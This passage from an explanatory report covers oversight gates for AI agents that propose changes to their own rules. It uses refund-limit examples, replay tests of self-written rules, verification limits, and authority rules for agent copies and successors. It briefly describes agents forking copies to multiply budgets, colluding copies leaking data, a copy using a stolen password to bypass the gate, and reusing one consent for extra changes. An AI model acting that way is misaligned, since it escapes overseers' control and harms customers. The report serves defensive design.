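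The system must also predict how its proposed change would affect a set of past cases. If the measured effect differs from the prediction, the proposal closes automatically. In one demonstration, the system initially notified someone when the risk score reached 0.80. In response to near misses, it lowered that threshold to 0.59. The change passed the tests and took effect without human approval.

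The rule is sensible for a system that can do harm only by acting, but a tighter invariant can block an action that people need. Suppose the refund agent reacts to a wave of false claims by lowering its limit from 200 to 20 euros. The next day the retailer recalls a 60-euro heater that can catch fire, and promises an immediate refund to anyone who stops using it. Thousands of claims now exceed the agent's limit and wait for a few clerks, and some customers keep using their heaters until the money arrives.

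Experiments show this drawback too. In a simulated airline, a gate built by Yu and colleagues refused 226 attempted changes to bookings, and the agent made 116 changes, compared with 353 without the gate. Only 3 of the 116 broke a rule, but that figure doesn't show how many of the refused changes a passenger needed. *Safe Personal RSI* (2026), a report by the developers of the personal health assistant Kicker, describes 20 attempts to repair risky instructions with ready-made clauses. None passed all the checks. Two stopped the violations that earlier tests had confirmed, but made the assistant less useful.

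Tightening one rule can also make the whole set less strict. Suppose the retailer requires review before it refunds a customer whose record shows three refunds in the past month. It then tightens its data rule so that the refund software can read only the current order. The software can no longer see the earlier refunds, so it pays a fourth without review. Neither rule has become less strict on its own, but together they now allow a payment that they previously prevented.

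This can't happen if every rule only removes permissions and none depends on another. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) combines the controls on several tools by taking the maximum, the minimum or the overlap, so adding a tool never relaxes the result. But the overlap can be empty even when every pair of tools is compatible, so testing the tools in pairs can miss the problem. For example, if one tool may store data in France or Spain, a second in Spain or Italy and a third in France or Italy, any two share a country, but no country is allowed for all three.

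Dependencies between rules are easy to create by accident. In the retail tests by Yu and colleagues, a customer's "yes" was supposed to cover one change. The gate's rule didn't apply to the tool that changes a customer's own address, so a change made with that tool didn't use up the "yes". In four cases, the agent then relied on the same "yes" to change the address on an order.

The retailer can catch many such effects by replaying past claims through the complete old and new sets of rules. If the new set allows anything that the old one blocked, the change loosens the rules and needs a person's approval, whatever the proposer called it. The gate should also refuse when a record is missing. With these two precautions, an on-call manager could safely tighten most rules alone. The retailer still has good reason to keep banning the agent from changing its own rules, because the agent can't judge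 how many customers a stricter limit would strand.

### Fixes that cause new faults

An agent that learns from its failures may propose hundreds of changes to its own instructions. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) let agents propose such changes while doing office, command-line and customer-service tasks. An agent could write itself a new rule when its work stalled or got worse. A program that the agent couldn't edit then decided whether to keep the rule.

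Where possible, the program replayed up to three past failures and up to two "protected" cases, which were sessions that had gone well by at least one measure. The rule stayed only if it improved the score that had prompted it by at least 0.05 in at least one replayed failure, and no measured score fell by 0.05 or more in any replayed case.

Across 16 runs with four models, the agents proposed 2,306 rules. The program rejected 383 of them because of replay. Of those, 172 hadn't fixed their target, and the other 211, or 55 percent, had fixed it but harmed something that used to work. An approver who asked only whether a change solved the problem would have accepted all 211, about a quarter of the 803 rules decided by replay.

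The true share of harmful fixes could be higher, since two protected cases can't reveal much. Replay was impossible on the command-line tasks, so the program used a weaker test with no protected cases, and that test rejected nothing. The rules were working instructions, not safety invariants, and some changes in score may have been chance. The experiment also didn't include agents that kept every rule they wrote, so it doesn't show how much the checking improved the agents' work.

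Approving rules one at a time also missed harm that built up. In one set of tasks, the agent's advantage over an unmodified copy fell from 0.017 in the first quarter of the run to −0.016 in the last, while its active rules grew from 13 to 70. Each remaining rule had passed its own test. The rules may have conflicted, or the agent may have had too many to attend to. Tayebati and colleagues also retested the whole set of rules on stored cases, but the decline was too small and spread out for that test to detect.

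A request to change an invariant should list the cases the change is meant to fix and, separately, the cases the current rule already handles well. Someone other than the proposer should choose the second list. After every ten or so approved changes, the approver should review the whole set of invariants again.

### A request to raise the refund limit

Take a larger retailer with the same 200-euro limit but no monthly cap on unreviewed payments. A manager asks to raise the limit to 500 euros. The company makes 10,000 refunds a month, 3 percent of them between 200 and 500 euros, with an average of 320 euros. The manager expects the agent to pay 4 percent of these wrongly. The amount that would go out without review each month is

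10,000 × 0.03 × 320 = 96,000 euros

and the expected loss is

96,000 × 0.04 = 3,840 euros

Clerks make mistakes too, so only part of the loss is new. If they would have passed a quarter of the wrong claims anyway, the change adds 2,880 euros a month in losses. It also saves 300 reviews, which are worth 1,500 euros at ten minutes each and 30 euros an hour. The higher limit would then cost the company 1,380 euros a month, or 4.60 euros per refund, and the approver has to decide whether a faster answer is worth that much to customers.

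Before deciding, the approver should ask some further questions.

- How many refunds does the 4 percent come from? If an auditor found 2 wrong refunds in a sample of 50, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 14 percent, and the expected loss from about 500 to 13,000 euros.
- Will people behave differently under the new limit? The sample came from claims that customers knew a clerk would read. A group that files 400 false claims a month for 195 euros each could switch to 495 euros and take another 120,000 euros a month. This matters far more than the 3,840 euros.
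- Are the wrong refunds larger than average? Twelve wrong refunds at 450 euros would cost 5,400 euros.
- Who produced the figures, and did the agent select the sample?
- Which other rules assume the old limit? Staff may look for fraud only in refunds just below 200 euros.
- How quickly would anyone notice a mistake, and who could restore the old limit?

The approver could also choose a compromise between 200 and 500 euros. The company could try 300 euros for two months, or allow 500 with a monthly cap of 120,000 euros on unreviewed refunds in the new range. The cap would leave room for the ordinary 96,000 euros, and in a sudden surge, refunds above the cap would go to the clerks.

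Withdrawing an invariant also loosens the constraints on the system, even if the rule looks obsolete. Before the head of payments agrees to withdraw one, she should see the incident or policy clause that led to it. She should also see a list of the other invariants that rely on it, as the refund limit relies on the ban on write access.

### A long series of changes

A gate that makes few mistakes will still make one eventually. Suppose it wrongly accepts 1 percent of unsafe proposals. Over 100 independent unsafe proposals, the chance that it accepts at least one is

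1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

or 63 percent.

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks whether any gate could judge an endless series of changes safely and still let the system improve. Let δₙ be the chance that the gate accepts proposal n if it is unsafe, and TPRₙ (the true positive rate) the chance that it accepts the proposal if it is safe. Scrivens requires both

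Σ δₙ < ∞  and  Σ TPRₙ = ∞

The first condition keeps the total risk bounded. A constant rate of 1 percent fails it because the sum grows without limit. Rates of 0.01/n² meet it because they add up to about 0.016, which keeps the chance of ever accepting an unsafe change below 2 percent. The second condition rules out a gate that stays safe by refusing almost everything. If the rates of accepting useful changes had a finite sum, the system would eventually stop improving.

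Scrivens proves that a gate that classifies proposals by their features can't meet both conditions if its false-acceptance rates shrink like c/nᵖ, with p greater than 1. The proof rests on the inequality

TPRₙ ≤ C × δₙᵝ

where β lies between 0 and 1, and C depends on how much safe and unsafe proposals differ. A gate that becomes stricter with unsafe proposals must also accept fewer safe ones. For p = 2 and β = 0.75, the right-hand side shrinks like 1/n^1.5, which has a finite sum, so the useful acceptances have one too.

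The theorem assumes that safe and unsafe proposals overlap, so that no combination of features occurs only among the safe ones. It also assumes that the difference between the two groups is finite in a certain statistical sense and stays the same over time, and that the proposals change continuous quantities, such as a model's weights. The theorem may not hold for rates that shrink more slowly, such as 1/(n ln² n), but even then a classifier accepts few useful changes. In one worked example, the features follow two bell curves one standard deviation apart, and the false-acceptance rates are allowed to add up to 1. The classifier would accept at most about 87 out of a million safe proposals.

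Scrivens's proposed solution is a gate that accepts only changes it can prove safe. Its δₙ is zero, and it can still accept a steady share of the safe changes. The simplest version starts from a system known to be safe by some margin m. If each unit of change in the system's parameters can reduce the margin by at most L, any change smaller than m/L is safe. Scrivens tested this on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. All 50 tested changes within the permitted distance were safe, but Scrivens had estimated L instead of proving it.

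The guarantee covers only the situations and the definition of safety that someone chose beforehand, and someone still has to ratify that definition. In the GPT-2 test, "safe" meant that the model's error measure on ordinary text stayed below twice its starting value, which has little to do with harm. The permitted changes all lie close to the starting point, so going further means verifying a new starting point.

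This should not worry a retailer that changes its refund limit twice a year, and Scrivens accepts that a classifier may be enough for a short series of changes. It matters for systems that propose changes every day. Soni's comparison of policies is a small example of a solution for those systems, because a program can prove that a limit of 150 euros allows no refund that a limit of 200 forbids, provided no other rule depends on the limit.

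### Copies and successors

Prohibitions should pass to every copy and successor of an agent, but permissions, such as paying up to 200 euros without review, should not pass automatically.

Zhu and Wang show what goes wrong if each successor inherits the whole grant. An agent with permission to spend 100 units makes two copies of itself, which can spend 200 between them. One copy may also keep the right to read private data while the other keeps the right to send messages outside, so that the pair can leak what neither could leak alone. Their remedy is to give authority to the family of agents as a whole:

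- A fork splits what is left. If the refund agent has used 5,000 euros of a 20,000-euro monthly cap, its two copies share the remaining 15,000.
- A replacement stops the old version and starts the new one in a single step, so that a crash can't leave both active.
- A withdrawal reaches all descendants. Every version carries the identifiers of its ancestors, and the gate checks them against a list of withdrawn ones before each action. Nobody has to find a copy that is offline, because the gate will refuse its next action.
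- A restored old version counts as a new one. It needs fresh approval and doesn't get back money that it has already spent.
- No version can approve itself or its successor, and neither can anyone under its control.

A rule that checked each successor separately gave the right answer in 29 of the 32 test cases, but failed to catch a budget being copied between siblings. The full scheme got all 32 right, though Zhu and Wang wrote both the scheme and the cases. The scheme covers only actions that pass through the gate, so it doesn't constrain a copy that has obtained the payment system's password.

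Exact copies can share one approval if the gate counts their refunds together. A successor with a different model needs new tests. *Safe Personal RSI* reports that a set of repaired instructions passed the adoption checks on one model and was then applied unchanged to a larger one, where it cut violations from 58 to 15 in 84 attacks. That is a big improvement, but it doesn't justify skipping the second round of tests.

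When an approved change turns out to be bad, anything built on it also needs to be checked. Gong and colleagues recommend linking each accepted update to its source, its evidence, the party that verified it and everything built on it. The retailer can then suspend the affected versions and retest them without shutting down all its agents.

### Emergency changes

Suppose a fault in the payment system charges 2,000 customers 340 euros twice on a Friday night. Every repayment is above the limit, and the clerks would need more than a week to approve them all. Waiting would harm customers who have done nothing wrong, but hurriedly raising the limit to 500 euros would also allow false claims to be paid. The retailer should have a procedure ready before anything like this happens.

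1. The board decides in advance who may act. One on-call manager may tighten a rule or stop the agent. Loosening a rule takes two people, one of whom is the owner of the rule or a named deputy. Nobody may use the emergency procedure to change the gate, the approval accounts or the procedure itself.
2. The two people write the narrowest exception that solves the problem. Here it allows one refund of exactly 340 euros on each of the 2,000 listed orders, to the card that paid, for a total of 680,000 euros. The agent may report the fault, but someone else must draw up the list from the payment records.
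3. They give the exception an end time, such as midnight on Sunday. The signed rules file contains both the normal rule and the exception, so the gate can return to the normal rule without loading an older file. The gate uses a clock that the agent can't change.
4. The gate tells the head of payments, the security engineer and the board as soon as the exception takes effect.
5. If the work isn't finished by the end time, the remaining refunds go to staff. The same two people can't renew the exception, because a chain of renewals would amount to a permanent change that nobody had ratified.
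6. Within five working days, someone who took no part in the decision checks every payment made under the exception. That person also asks whether the danger was real, whether a narrower exception would have worked, and whether the normal rule needs a permanent change. Any permanent change goes through ordinary approval.

An emergency tightening, by contrast, should not end automatically, because that would loosen a rule without anyone's approval. In Zhu and Wang's scheme, missing evidence never becomes permission when time runs out. If the on-call manager cuts the limit to 50 euros during an attack, the lower limit should stay until the head of payments decides, and the procedure should give her a deadline, such as noon on Monday. A hospital can't always wait that long, so its committee should decide in advance which doctor must review an emergency tightening, and within how many minutes.
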